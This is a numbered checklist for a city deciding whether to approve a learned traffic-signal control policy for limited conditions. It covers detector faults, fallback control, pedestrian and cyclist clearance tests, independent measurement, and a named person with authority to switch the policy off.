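A city can approve the controller for only some conditions, such as dry daylight, if the signal automatically switches to its fallback control in all others. The answer to each question below should be yes for the conditions the city wants to approve.

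1. **Do the fixed protections work with the policy connected?** Testers should send every possible phase request, including forbidden ones, and confirm that no minimum green, yellow, all-red or pedestrian time gets shorter.
2. **Do the time limits hold without detectors?** Set every reading to zero, then to a constant call, and measure the longest red in each lane.
3. **Has someone measured the detectors at this junction?** The error rates should cover each lane in each approved condition, and a detector trained on daytime pictures needs its own test at night.
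4. **Does the policy beat a well-tuned actuated signal with the same faulty readings?** Check the average weighted by how often each fault occurs, and the longest wait in the worst fault.
5. **Do fault flags reach the controller?** Unplug a detector, blank a camera and time how long the signal takes to respond.
6. **Does the fallback work?** Cut the power to the policy computer and the network link in the middle of a pedestrian crossing phase. The phase should finish normally and the stored plan take over.
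7. **Is the fallback plan up to date?** It will run when conditions are worst, so someone should have recalculated it from recent counts.
8. **Can a cyclist, a motorcyclist and a slow walker each get a green and clear the junction in time?** Send real people through at a quiet hour, with someone ready to stop the traffic.
9. **Has the policy run on live data through the relevant season?** Compare those readings with the ones it trained on, and investigate any combination that the simulator never produced.
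10. **Will independent sensors measure the result?** Travel times should come from phones, number plates or a separate camera.
11. **Does one named person have the authority to turn the policy off?** That person needs written triggers, such as a red beyond the limit or a rise in drivers running it, and a repair crew with a deadline.
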